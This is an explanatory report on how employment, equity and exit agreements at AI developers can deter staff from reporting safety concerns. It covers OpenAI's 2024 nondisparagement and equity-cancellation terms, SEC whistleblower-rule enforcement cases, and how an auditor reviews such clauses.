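# Reviewing employment agreements for clauses that deter employees from reporting safety concerns

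## Contract terms that discourage employees from reporting safety concerns

Employees of AI developers sign a series of contracts, from the offer letter to the exit paperwork, and some of the terms discourage them from reporting dangers they have seen at work. A deterrent clause is a contract or policy term that makes a reasonable employee less willing to report a concern, whether or not a court would enforce it. An auditor reviewing a company's contracts looks for these clauses, judges how serious they are and checks that the company has repaired them.

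Employees are often the first to know about safety problems. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misstates the test results. Only insiders would know this, and it is far from certain that the company would have broken any law.

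Contract terms that discourage employees from reporting safety concerns drew wide attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) presents this complaint alongside later cases.

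Some laws already protect people who report concerns. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about possible violations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, protects certain safety reports. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that AI companies can neutralise a whistleblower statute through the agreements they require employees to sign. SB 53 applies to contracts as well as policies, as Gantt, a Harvard law student, notes on OnLabor, but it covers a fairly narrow group of employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, deliberately did not examine how whistleblower protections interact with nondisclosure agreements.

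A clause can deter employees from speaking even if it never comes before a court. In November 2026, staff at DeepMind in London were objecting to a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer. The promise outlasts the job, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which drew on a Washington Post report. Google told the Post that it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays one employee's reply that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Bullock and Arnold make the same point about nondisclosure agreements in general, since the threat of a lawsuit can discourage someone even where the lawsuit would fail. Few employees can tell which clauses a court would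 strike down, and anyone who breaks one to find out risks a costly lawsuit.

### One employee's documents

Suppose an engineer joins an American AI company and leaves after four years. The first document the engineer receives is an offer letter. Orrick's *Start-Up Forms Library* (2022), a law firm's collection of templates for young companies, includes an offer letter that sets out the job, the salary and a grant of equity, either stock options (the right to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock. The equity vests over four years, so the engineer earns it by staying. Under the template's suggested schedule, a quarter vests after the first year and one forty-eighth of the total vests each month after that.

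The offer letter also binds the engineer to most of the other documents. To take the job, the engineer must sign the attached confidentiality and inventions agreement, which typically contains a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information and gives the company the rights to the engineer's inventions. An equity plan governs all employees' equity awards, and an award agreement governs the engineer's own. The engineer must also comply with all company policies "as such policies are changed from time to time", so a code of conduct that the company rewrites three years later applies to people who never signed the new version. Finally, an arbitration agreement sends employment disputes, including retaliation claims, to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Orrick's template includes this agreement as a section of the offer letter, while other companies use a separate document.

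That arbitration section does preserve the engineer's right to communicate with any government body about an actual or potential violation of law. This is a carve-out, meaning wording that exempts certain disclosures from a restriction. It limits only the arbitration agreement, so the engineer has to check whether the confidentiality agreement has one too. It also covers only violations of law, which leaves out the kind of danger that Bullock and Arnold describe.

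On departure the company may offer a separation agreement: money or another benefit in return for promises. These usually include a general release, which is a waiver of the legal claims the signer may have against the employer, and sometimes a nondisparagement clause or fresh confidentiality terms. The engineer can refuse, but refusal does not undo the earlier documents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who turned down OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed on joining, as AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* records. (AIWI is a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.)

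An auditor who reads these documents separately can miss their combined effect. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, provides an example in its *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2026). By default, an employee who leaves in the ordinary way has 60 days to exercise vested options, but one whom the company dismisses for "cause" loses them that day. Unless another agreement defines the word, cause includes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information and a material violation of any company policy, and the company decides in its sole discretion whether a dismissal was for cause. The definition contains no exception for reports to a regulator, though another document might. A separate agreement sends claims over the plan to arbitration. An employee would need to read at least the confidentiality agreement, the relevant policies, the equity plan and the arbitration agreement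 to learn what they could lose by telling an outsider about a failed safety test.

### The kinds of clause

In 2016 the SEC's examination office told investment advisers and brokers which provisions its staff looked for in compliance manuals, codes of ethics, employment agreements and severance agreements when checking compliance with whistleblower rules. The first five rows below follow that list, as set out in WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016). The other rows cover terms that matter more at companies where staff hold a lot of equity or sign broad exit agreements. The sample sentences are illustrations and do not come from any company's contract.

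| Clause | How it deters | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause with no carve-out | Appears to forbid even a report to a regulator | "Employee shall not disclose any non-public information about the Company to anyone." |
| Disclosure only as required by law | Allows an answer to a subpoena but no voluntary report | "Employee may disclose Confidential Information only where the law requires it." |
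| Notice or consent | Reveals the reporter to the company in advance | "Employee shall obtain the Legal Department's consent before contacting any agency." |
| Award waiver | Gives up any money a regulator would pay for a tip | "Employee waives any payment from a government agency for information about the Company." |
| Declaration of no involvement | Leaves a person who has already reported to confess, lie or turn down the deal | "Employee confirms that Employee has not assisted any investigation of the Company." |
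| Nondisparagement clause | Can cover true statements based on public facts | "Employee shall not make any statement that could harm the Company's reputation." |
| Secrecy of the agreement | Stops colleagues and outsiders from learning of the other clauses | "Employee shall not reveal the existence or terms of this Agreement." |
| Forfeiture or clawback | Lets the company cancel or recover pay or equity already earned | "The Company may cancel vested shares if it determines that Employee has breached any duty." |
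| Exclusion from tender offers | Shuts a holder out of an organised sale, often the only way to turn a private company's equity into cash | "The Company may exclude any holder from a tender offer at its sole discretion." |
| General release with no carve-out | Gives up a claim for retaliation along with every other claim | "Employee releases the Company from all claims, known or unknown." |
| Confidential arbitration | Hides one employee's dispute from the next employee with the same problem | "The parties shall arbitrate all disputes and keep the proceedings and outcome confidential." |

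These clauses do not always deter reporting. Most employers need a confidentiality agreement, and severance pay is ordinarily given in exchange for a general release. Whether a clause deters reporting depends largely on its carve-outs and on whom the employee wants to tell.

### Four audiences for a concern

An employee might take a safety concern to a manager or an internal channel such as a hotline. They might also take it to a regulator, an outside evaluator (someone from another organisation who tests the company's models or checks its safety practices) or the public, directly or through a journalist. A clause may allow employees to speak to regulators and outside evaluators but not to the public.

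In January 2026, OpenAI published a revised policy on raising concerns. Employees may go to their manager, human resources, the compliance or legal teams, or an anonymous line, and OpenAI (2026) states that they have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California Attorney General's office. Confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. An engineer could presumably report the details of a failed safety test to one of those agencies, but would run a real risk by publishing them.

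Contract drafters can easily overlook outside evaluators. An employee's confidentiality agreement may predate the company's invitation to evaluators and make no mention of it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees might worry about breach of contract when they share information with external reviewers. It suggests a simple remedy, which is for management to explain what the agreements cover and tell staff what they should share. Without that guidance, cautious employees tell evaluators only what the company has already approved.

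The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, also distinguishes between audiences. It would protect reports to officials and reports inside the company but, in Bullock and Arnold's reading, probably not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. A clause that bars disclosure to the public is therefore a deterrent, but it may or may not break the law. The audit needs to record separately whether a clause deters reporting and whether it is unlawful.

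Of the four, the internal channel is the easiest for a company to demonstrate, but it is the weakest evidence that employees will report concerns. An auditor can call the hotline and confirm that someone answers, opens a case and keeps the caller's name out of the file. This doesn't show whether an engineer would call if most of their family's savings were in company equity. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo's stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI introduced its anonymous, round-the-clock hotline in April 2024, the month before its exit agreements became public. For a time, staff had the hotline but still faced the prospect of an exit contract that put their vested equity at risk.

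Testimony from insiders supports this. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews in which many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how the procedure worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Because a campaign selected these quotations, they show that the fear exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch; the company denied any connection. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case and that the remaining employees notice this, which might spread the fear. It is therefore impossible to tell from a hotline's call log alone whether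 a company that receives few calls has few problems or frightened staff.

### What an employer may properly keep secret

Employers have good reasons to keep some information secret, and a company can easily dismiss an auditor's findings if they ignore those reasons. Trade secrets are the clearest case, and Bullock and Arnold concede that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees give important technical secrets to competitors. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, need even stricter protection because anyone who copies them may be able to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security details can help an attacker if they become public before the company fixes the flaw. Personal data, such as users' conversations or colleagues' personnel files, belongs to people who never agreed to its release.

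An employee can regard a disclosure as a safety warning while the employer regards it as a leak. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Clear carve-outs will not end every such dispute, but they let employees work out beforehand which disclosures are safe to make.

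A company's legitimate need for secrecy supports a limited confidentiality clause. The company can forbid staff to send model weights to anyone and still leave them free to tell a regulator that it guards the weights badly. That need is a much weaker reason for other clauses in the table. Where a confidentiality clause already covers weights and user data, a nondisparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism. An award waiver doesn't seem to protect any secret.

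### What the auditor delivers

Before reading any contracts, the auditor writes down criteria for what makes a clause deterrent, and for which audience. Otherwise two readers will grade the same sentence differently. The auditor also has to define the population, meaning all the documents the audit will draw a conclusion about. A useful population is every agreement still in force with a current or former employee, rather than just the contracts that the legal department sent over.

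For each finding, the auditor then records the clause's wording, the audience it keeps employees from speaking to, and the number of people it still binds, including former employees. That number matters because companies tend to change the template for new contracts before they amend existing ones. The A.V. Club reports that Google has begun to remove the nondisparagement clause from new DeepMind contracts but has not updated the old ones. An auditor who read only this month's contract might miss the clause, even though it remains in the contracts of the employees who object to it.

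The audit ends by gathering evidence that the people who signed restrictive agreements have been told of the corrections. Andrews, Manley and Turoff, writing about the SEC examiners' 2016 alert, list steps a company can take beyond rewording its agreements. It can notify employees who signed restrictive agreements of their right to contact the authorities. It can also write to former employees who signed severance agreements to tell them that those agreements do not prohibit them from communicating with the SEC or seeking an award. The auditor checks a company's statement that it has sent these notices by comparing the list of people who received them with the list of people who signed.

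## How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit contract forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later Vox published a second report, with key documents that show how the threat worked.

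### The equity papers

OpenAI was then a private company valued at about $80 billion, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity. They held this equity as profit-sharing units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which held an interest in Aestas, LLC. An employee's rights therefore depended on a unit grant agreement and on the governing agreements of both Aestas companies.

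The most important rule is in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023). After leaving, a member has 60 days to sign and deliver a general release, "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", covering everything up to the departure. If they don't, their units fall to zero, including the vested ones, and they must return any distributions that the cancellation has undone.

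This clause let OpenAI decide the terms of the "general release", and employees could not read those terms until they left. The clause did not mention criticising the company, and an employee who read it in 2023 would probably have taken "general release" to mean the usual waiver of claims.

The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at fair market value at any time and choose who could sell in a tender offer. The company could also remove a member whose continued membership it judged in good faith to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel that person's units at its sole discretion. Vox described this power as covering any employee the company terminates. The Aestas text is narrower because it requires one of a few listed grounds, although "materially adverse" could presumably cover a former employee who publicly attacks the company.

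### The letter and the release

People who resigned in 2024 received a letter confirming their last day. In the copy Vox published, OpenAI (2024) told the employee to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units. The company would provide the agreement later, "if applicable". The letter does not mention nondisparagement. At this stage the employee knew their equity was at risk but not what OpenAI wanted in exchange.

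They found out from the General Release, a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs. Its first paragraph sets out what the employee receives, which is permission to keep the units that have already vested. There is no severance pay. In return, the employee gives up all claims against OpenAI that the law allows a person to waive, and the list expressly includes claims for whistleblowing and retaliation. An ordinary general release would have stopped at about this point. OpenAI's contained further terms:

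- Paragraph 10 obliges the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but are liable if any of those people talk.
- Paragraph 11 allows OpenAI to recover the equity, along with its legal costs, if it establishes a breach.
- Paragraph 12 restates the duty of confidentiality and counts staffing, policies, "contract provisions and philosophies" as proprietary information.
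- Paragraph 14 bans disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It also protects the company's officers, employees and investors, and it has no end date.
- Paragraph 24 makes the agreement void unless the employee signs within seven days.

Piper reported that a former employee would break the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed. Her description may slightly overstate the restriction, because paragraph 10 refers to the agreement's terms rather than its existence. Vox eventually published three versions of the exit documents, though, and Piper may have been describing another one. The difference is small in practice, because a former employee could hardly explain their silence without revealing one of the terms.

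The release made an exception that let former employees file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information, though they waived any money that might result. A 2024 complaint to the SEC cited that waiver. The release had no similar exception for giving information to journalists or outside evaluators.

### The seven-day deadline

An employee who missed the seven-day deadline still had 53 days under the Aestas agreement to deliver a release, but the company had to find that release acceptable. The employee therefore needed OpenAI either to send a new copy or to approve a different text.

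Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, the company warned them that not signing "could impact your equity" and assured them that it was "just doing things by the book". After a former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI sent him new papers in which it threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, rather than to cancel his units.

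Specialists disputed that this was standard practice. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". In *OpenAI Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes speaking to a lawyer who drafts such agreements and had contacted him to defend OpenAI. The lawyer considered it normal to ask people with equity for a nondisparagement promise, but found a seven-day deadline highly unusual and not acceptable. Deadlines of 21 days are more typical. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone resisted, but even if that is right, an employee reading paragraph 24 could not have known it.

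It is hard to say how rare such agreements are. Piper looked for comparable cases and found only one at another major company, TikTok. However, people bound by a secret agreement can't report it, so such a search will tend to miss some.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He had resigned by 18 April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) arrived. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that about $2 million in equity was at stake.

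Because Kokotajlo had not signed the release, he had not promised to keep it secret and could publicly confirm what refusing had cost him. *OpenAI Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that a person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused before Kokotajlo. But OpenAI later referred to times "when people didn't sign the departure documents". Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy at the company, also stated that he was under no nondisparagement obligation to it, according to the forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. Refusals were probably rare but not unknown.

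Mowshowitz argues that the lack of public criticism from former staff could no longer count as strong evidence in OpenAI's favour, since people who had signed the agreements could neither criticise the company nor explain their silence. Before May 2024, an observer might have found that silence mildly reassuring.

### What the executives had signed

After the first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company considered this a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

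The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. Four days later Vox published documents with the signatures of several senior executives, including Altman's.

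| Document | Signed for OpenAI by | What a reader learns | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Units fall to zero without an acceptable release within 60 days | What the release will contain |
| Departure letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel | This employee must sign a release to keep vested units | That the release restricts speech |
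| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Nondisparagement, secrecy and a seven-day deadline | That OpenAI can still buy back the units or block their sale |

The General Release comes closest to revealing the whole threat, but employees saw it only when they were leaving, and those who signed it could not warn their colleagues.

Gizmodo took the leak as a sign that Altman did know. His signature appears three times on the Aestas agreement, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. The signatures are good evidence that he approved the cancellation rule, but weaker evidence that he had read it. The rule does not mention nondisparagement, so he could have known about the rule without knowing what the release contained. Mowshowitz accepts that a chief executive can't read every legal document, but doubts that lawyers would insert terms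 this extreme unless someone asked for them. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI elsewhere said it noticed the problem in February. On either account, the company was still using exit papers with the restrictive terms on 29 April, after it had noticed the problem.

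Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never clawed anything back, may well be true. Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity, but he may have regarded it as lost when he refused to sign, without OpenAI ever cancelling it. Even if the claim is true, it is little evidence of the clause's effect, because a company has no reason to cancel the equity of people who sign. An auditor who asked only how often OpenAI had used its clawback would have heard "never" and might have concluded that the clause was harmless.

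On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". It said it would drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from theirs.

### Whether a court would have enforced the agreement

A lawyer writing in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a forum post, argued that the agreement was completely unenforceable, with two caveats. The lawyer had not seen the contracts and relied on media reports and general principles of contract law.

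The lawyer's main argument rests on consideration, the legal requirement that each side of a contract give something in return for the other's promise. An employer can usually impose new terms on current staff because it offers continued employment in return. Departing employees get no further employment, and their vested units are already theirs. Letting them keep the units gives them nothing new, so under this argument their promise of silence doesn't bind them. The lawyer also argued that a lifelong ban on criticism is not a standard part of a general release.

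The published documents support much of this. OpenAI listed the vested units as the only thing of monetary value the employee would receive. If anything, OpenAI's public defence weakened its legal position. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked what employees had received for signing if they would have kept their equity anyway, as the company now maintained.

The lawyer acknowledged two possible replies from OpenAI. An earlier contract might define "general release" more broadly, or the company might have offered something extra, such as a promise not to disparage the employee. The Aestas agreement suggests a third. It made the units conditional on a release from the start, so OpenAI could argue that employees never owned them outright and that keeping them was a real benefit. This seems a reasonable defence of the waiver of claims, which the equity papers had announced in advance,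 but a much weaker one of the nondisparagement clause, which those papers had not announced.

One commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* suggested that departing employees have their own lawyer draft a plain general release and deliver it to OpenAI. This would meet the 60-day condition without any promise of silence, but OpenAI could have declared the document unacceptable. Another commenter pointed to a California statute on disclosing unlawful conduct and to a federal labour board decision against separation agreements with nondisparagement and secrecy terms. They doubted that either would help much, because unsafe research is not necessarily unlawful and the board's decision was about collective bargaining rights.

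These arguments did little to relieve the pressure on someone with a week to decide. An employee who refused to sign might have had to sue to get their units back. One who signed and then spoke out, trusting that the clause was void, risked losing the units and having to pay OpenAI's legal costs in a private arbitration. Suppose a lawyer had put the chance of winning at 90%. For someone with $2 million at stake, the remaining 10% is an expected loss of $200,000, before their own legal fees, and they would gain only the freedom to criticise a former employer. Even if they had defeated the cancellation rule, OpenAI would still have controlled tender offers, so they might have owned units they could not sell.

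A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz observed that when a legal right is expensive and risky to use, few people try, which makes using it look even riskier. Secrecy at OpenAI added to the problem, because departing employees could not find out whether anyone had tried to use their rights.

### What a partial review would have missed

An auditor who read only OpenAI's offer letters in early 2024 would probably have found little to object to. At most, the auditor might have seen a line requiring employees to sign a general release when they left, which is common.

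An auditor would have learned more from the equity papers, but might also have been misled more by them. They would have found the 60-day rule and rightly objected to a clawback of vested equity. But they would probably have assumed that employees could avoid the clawback by waiving old claims, so they would have reported a financial problem and missed the restriction on speech. They would also have missed the seven-day deadline, which is in the release, and the refusals to extend it, which are only in emails to individual employees.

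The requirement that a release be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" should have prompted the auditor to look further, because it makes an employee's equity depend on a document that is not attached. The auditor needs to obtain every version of the release the company has sent, and the accompanying messages.

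## The SEC rule against impeding whistleblowers

The SEC has repeatedly penalised companies for contracts that, like OpenAI's General Release, let people file charges with government agencies but make them give up any money that results. It does so under Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding whistleblowers. The rule took effect in August 2011, and the SEC has brought cases over contract wording since 2015. Those cases are a good source of audit criteria, although the rule covers only a small part of what staff at an AI company might want to report.

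### What the rule forbids

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains that a person whose original information leads to a successful case may receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. The SEC wrote Rule 21F-17 to stop employers from undermining the programme.

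The rule's official text, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with" the SEC's staff about "a possible securities law violation". This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", except for agreements about certain information from a lawyer's representation of a client. Under a second paragraph, once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the staff may talk to the employee without first asking the company's lawyers.

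Because it says "no person," the rule could seemingly apply to anyone, as Bishop remarks in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*. The SEC has applied it to private companies, which matters because many AI developers are private. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) settled charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, over the separation agreements it had used since 2020. Monolith was small, with a workforce that *Think Because You Are a Private Company* puts at 236, and Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* reports that 22 former employees had signed the agreements. Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, was also no longer publicly traded by the time of the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026).

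The "individual" whom the rule protects need not be an employee. J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release when it paid them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting the agency themselves, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Later in 2024, the SEC settled with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers over similar restrictions. Some of their clients had to declare that they had not reported the dispute to a securities regulator and promise that they never would, according to the National Law Review. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* covers the first cases over consulting agreements, also from 2024. By the same logic, a freelancer hired to test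 an AI developer's model should have the same protection as the developer's engineers.

"Impede" is broader than "prohibit" because a term can make a report harder or less worthwhile without banning it. California's SB 53 uses the narrower verb "prevents". The SEC rule also refers to communicating "directly", so a clause that sends every report through the company's lawyers can impede an employee even if the report still reaches the SEC.

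### Why an unused clause can break the rule

The SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording against KBR, a Houston engineering company. KBR's investigators interviewed employees about possible misconduct and had witnesses sign a form that barred them from discussing the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". Anyone who discussed it without authorization could lose their job. Company policy did not require the form, but KBR included it with its manual on investigations. It had used the form since before the rule existed.

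*In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) acknowledges that the SEC knew of no case in which KBR's form had kept an employee from contacting the agency, or in which KBR had tried to enforce the form. The SEC still found a violation because the wording itself impeded communication. KBR paid $130,000 and added a statement that witnesses do not need to get the company's permission or notify it before they report to an agency.

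The text of the rule supports this reading. Enforcement comes after the word "including", so it is an example of a forbidden action, not a condition for a violation. The reading also makes practical sense, because employees frightened into silence by a clause will rarely tell the SEC about it. If the agency had to find such an employee, the most effective clauses would be the hardest to challenge. The SEC made similar statements about the lack of enforcement or silenced employees in the Foot Locker case and, according to Jenner & Block, in its 2024 cases.

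However, Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) states that every SEC action to protect whistleblowers has ended in a settlement, so a court may never have decided whether the disputed wording actually impedes anyone. The KBR and Foot Locker orders also state that their findings bind no one else. An auditor can therefore write that the SEC has treated a kind of wording as a violation, but should not describe that wording as illegal under settled law.

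### The cases by type of defect

| Defect | Case | What the wording did | Civil penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before reporting | KBR, 2015 | Barred witnesses from discussing internal interviews unless the law department agreed | $130,000 | SEC |
| Award waiver | Monolith, private company, 2023 | Made certain departing employees give up whistleblower awards | $225,000 | SEC |
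| Award waiver | Seven public companies, September 2024 | Allowed charges and claims but not awards | More than $3 million together | Davis Polk |
| Award waiver | Foot Locker, 2026 | Made severance pay conditional on giving up awards | $148,000 | SEC |
| Disclosure only as required by law, with advance notice | Consulting agreements at two of the seven companies, September 2024 | Ruled out voluntary reports by consultants | Included in the $3 million | Davis Polk |
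| Client release that allows answers only | J.P. Morgan Securities, January 2024 | Let clients respond to the SEC but not approach it | $18 million | SEC |
| Client release with a promise never to report | A broker-dealer and two investment advisers, September 2024 | Made some clients deny past reports and rule out future ones | $240,000 together | National Law Review |

Davis Polk lists two further defective clauses identified in 2023 settlements. One required former employees to notify the company when an agency asked them for information about a complaint. The other, in a separation agreement, required the employee to declare that they had filed no complaint with any agency.

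Penalties vary too much to measure how bad a clause is. Among the seven companies, they ranged from $19,500 to $1.39 million. Acadia Healthcare paid the most, while IDEX, an industrial manufacturer, paid $75,000, according to FX News Group's *SEC fines seven cos more than $3M in total*. Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) suggests that this might become a benchmark, but Monolith's penalty was about $10,200 per signer. At Foot Locker's rate, an AI developer with 500 defective agreements would pay $500,000, a trivial sum for a company worth billions.

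### Foot Locker

From at least July 2020 to June 2024, about 148 departing Foot Locker employees signed separation agreements to receive severance pay. They included senior executives, directors, and finance and legal staff, some of whom were presumably well placed to notice a securities violation. The company used several templates for layoffs, wider reductions in force and individual departures, but all of them contained the same waiver of whistleblower awards.

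The relevant paragraph first preserved employees' right to file a charge with a government agency or take part in an investigation, and it named the SEC. The next sentence, however, required employees to give up "any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted, even if an agency sought the money on their behalf.

Accounts conflict on when Foot Locker removed the waiver. According to the SEC, the company began phasing it out in March 2024, before the agency's staff contacted it about the issue. But Foot Locker did not update every form, and some agreements contained the waiver until June. Troutman writes that the company had fully removed the wording before SEC staff contacted it. Debevoise writes that the company changed certain forms only when SEC staff contacted it in June.

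The order does not settle the matter, because it gives no date for the contact. It credits Foot Locker with steps it took promptly afterwards to comply with the rule, which suggests that something still needed fixing, though that might have been notices to former employees and not the templates. The safest conclusion is that Foot Locker started the repair on its own initiative, and that outsiders cannot tell whether it also finished the repair that way.

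In May 2026 Foot Locker, which Dick's Sporting Goods had bought in September 2025, agreed to pay $148,000 without admitting the findings. Pillsbury, a law firm, considers the case notable because the SEC brought it even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors and the company had cooperated and taken corrective steps.

It was also the SEC's first settlement of this kind since January 2025 and the first under its current chair, Paul Atkins. Troutman see continuity with the previous leadership. Debevoise think the agency may now be less active but will still pursue wording that its staff consider a clear violation. One settlement in about 16 months, after at least eight in September 2024 alone, fits Debevoise's view better.

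An auditor can learn more from the three months between March and June than from the penalty, because someone who asked Foot Locker for its current separation agreement then could have received a corrected form while some departing employees were still signing the old one.

### Why permission to report did not cure the award waivers

All seven companies in the 2024 cases, as well as Monolith, had wording that preserved the employee's freedom to file a claim or charge. Monolith's agreements recognised a right to take part in government investigations but "not the right to recover money damages", as quoted in the National Law Review. A lawyer for any of these companies could have cited this wording to argue that nothing stopped employees from reporting.

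The SEC argues that an award waiver removes the incentive Congress created to encourage reports. Even if an agreement permits reporting, an employee who reports may lose income. Suppose a finance manager expects that reporting a fraud would cost $400,000 in future earnings, and sees a 25% chance that the SEC would collect $10 million as a result. An award would be between $1 million and $3 million, so its expected value is between $250,000 and $750,000, which might well cover the loss. If the manager has signed an award waiver, the expected award is zero and the $400,000 loss remains.

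The SEC's view that award waivers violate the rule seems the better reading, although a court might disagree. "Any action to impede" is broad enough to include removing a reason to speak, and the SEC's reading fits the purpose of the programme. The companies had a reasonable counterargument, because the rule protects "communicating" and someone who has waived an award can communicate as freely as before. Some people would also report a fraud without an award.

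Many of these waivers were probably drafted carelessly. An employee who accepts severance can generally agree not to collect personal damages from a later discrimination charge, and a drafter seeking the fullest possible release can easily extend that wording to every agency. Jenner & Block warns that staff focused on getting a full release may create this liability inadvertently. An auditor who finds an award waiver has found a defect, but not proof that anyone intended to silence employees.

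A sentence that permits reports therefore doesn't show that the rest of the agreement complies with the rule. The auditor also has to check whether a later sentence weakens it. The section on testing confidentiality and nondisparagement wording covers how to draft a carve-out that also protects awards.

### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter on 1 July to Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair. The letter became public on 13 July. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations:

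- nondisparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep secret the agreements that contained the violations
- a waiver of whistleblower awards

The consent requirement, if OpenAI had one, closely resembles KBR's. The award waiver resembles Monolith's, and the SEC penalised seven more companies for such waivers two months after the letter. J.P. Morgan's releases are a partial precedent for the secrecy allegation, since they required clients to keep both the settlement and the facts behind it confidential. The nondisparagement allegation has the least support in these cases, none of which was based on a nondisparagement clause.

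The General Release that Vox published clearly supports the allegation about awards. It is weaker evidence for the allegations about consent and nondisparagement, because it has an exception for agencies. The whistleblowers may have submitted other agreements, such as those employees sign when they join. The press release comes from the complainants' lawyers, so it is not enough on its own to establish what OpenAI's contracts contained.

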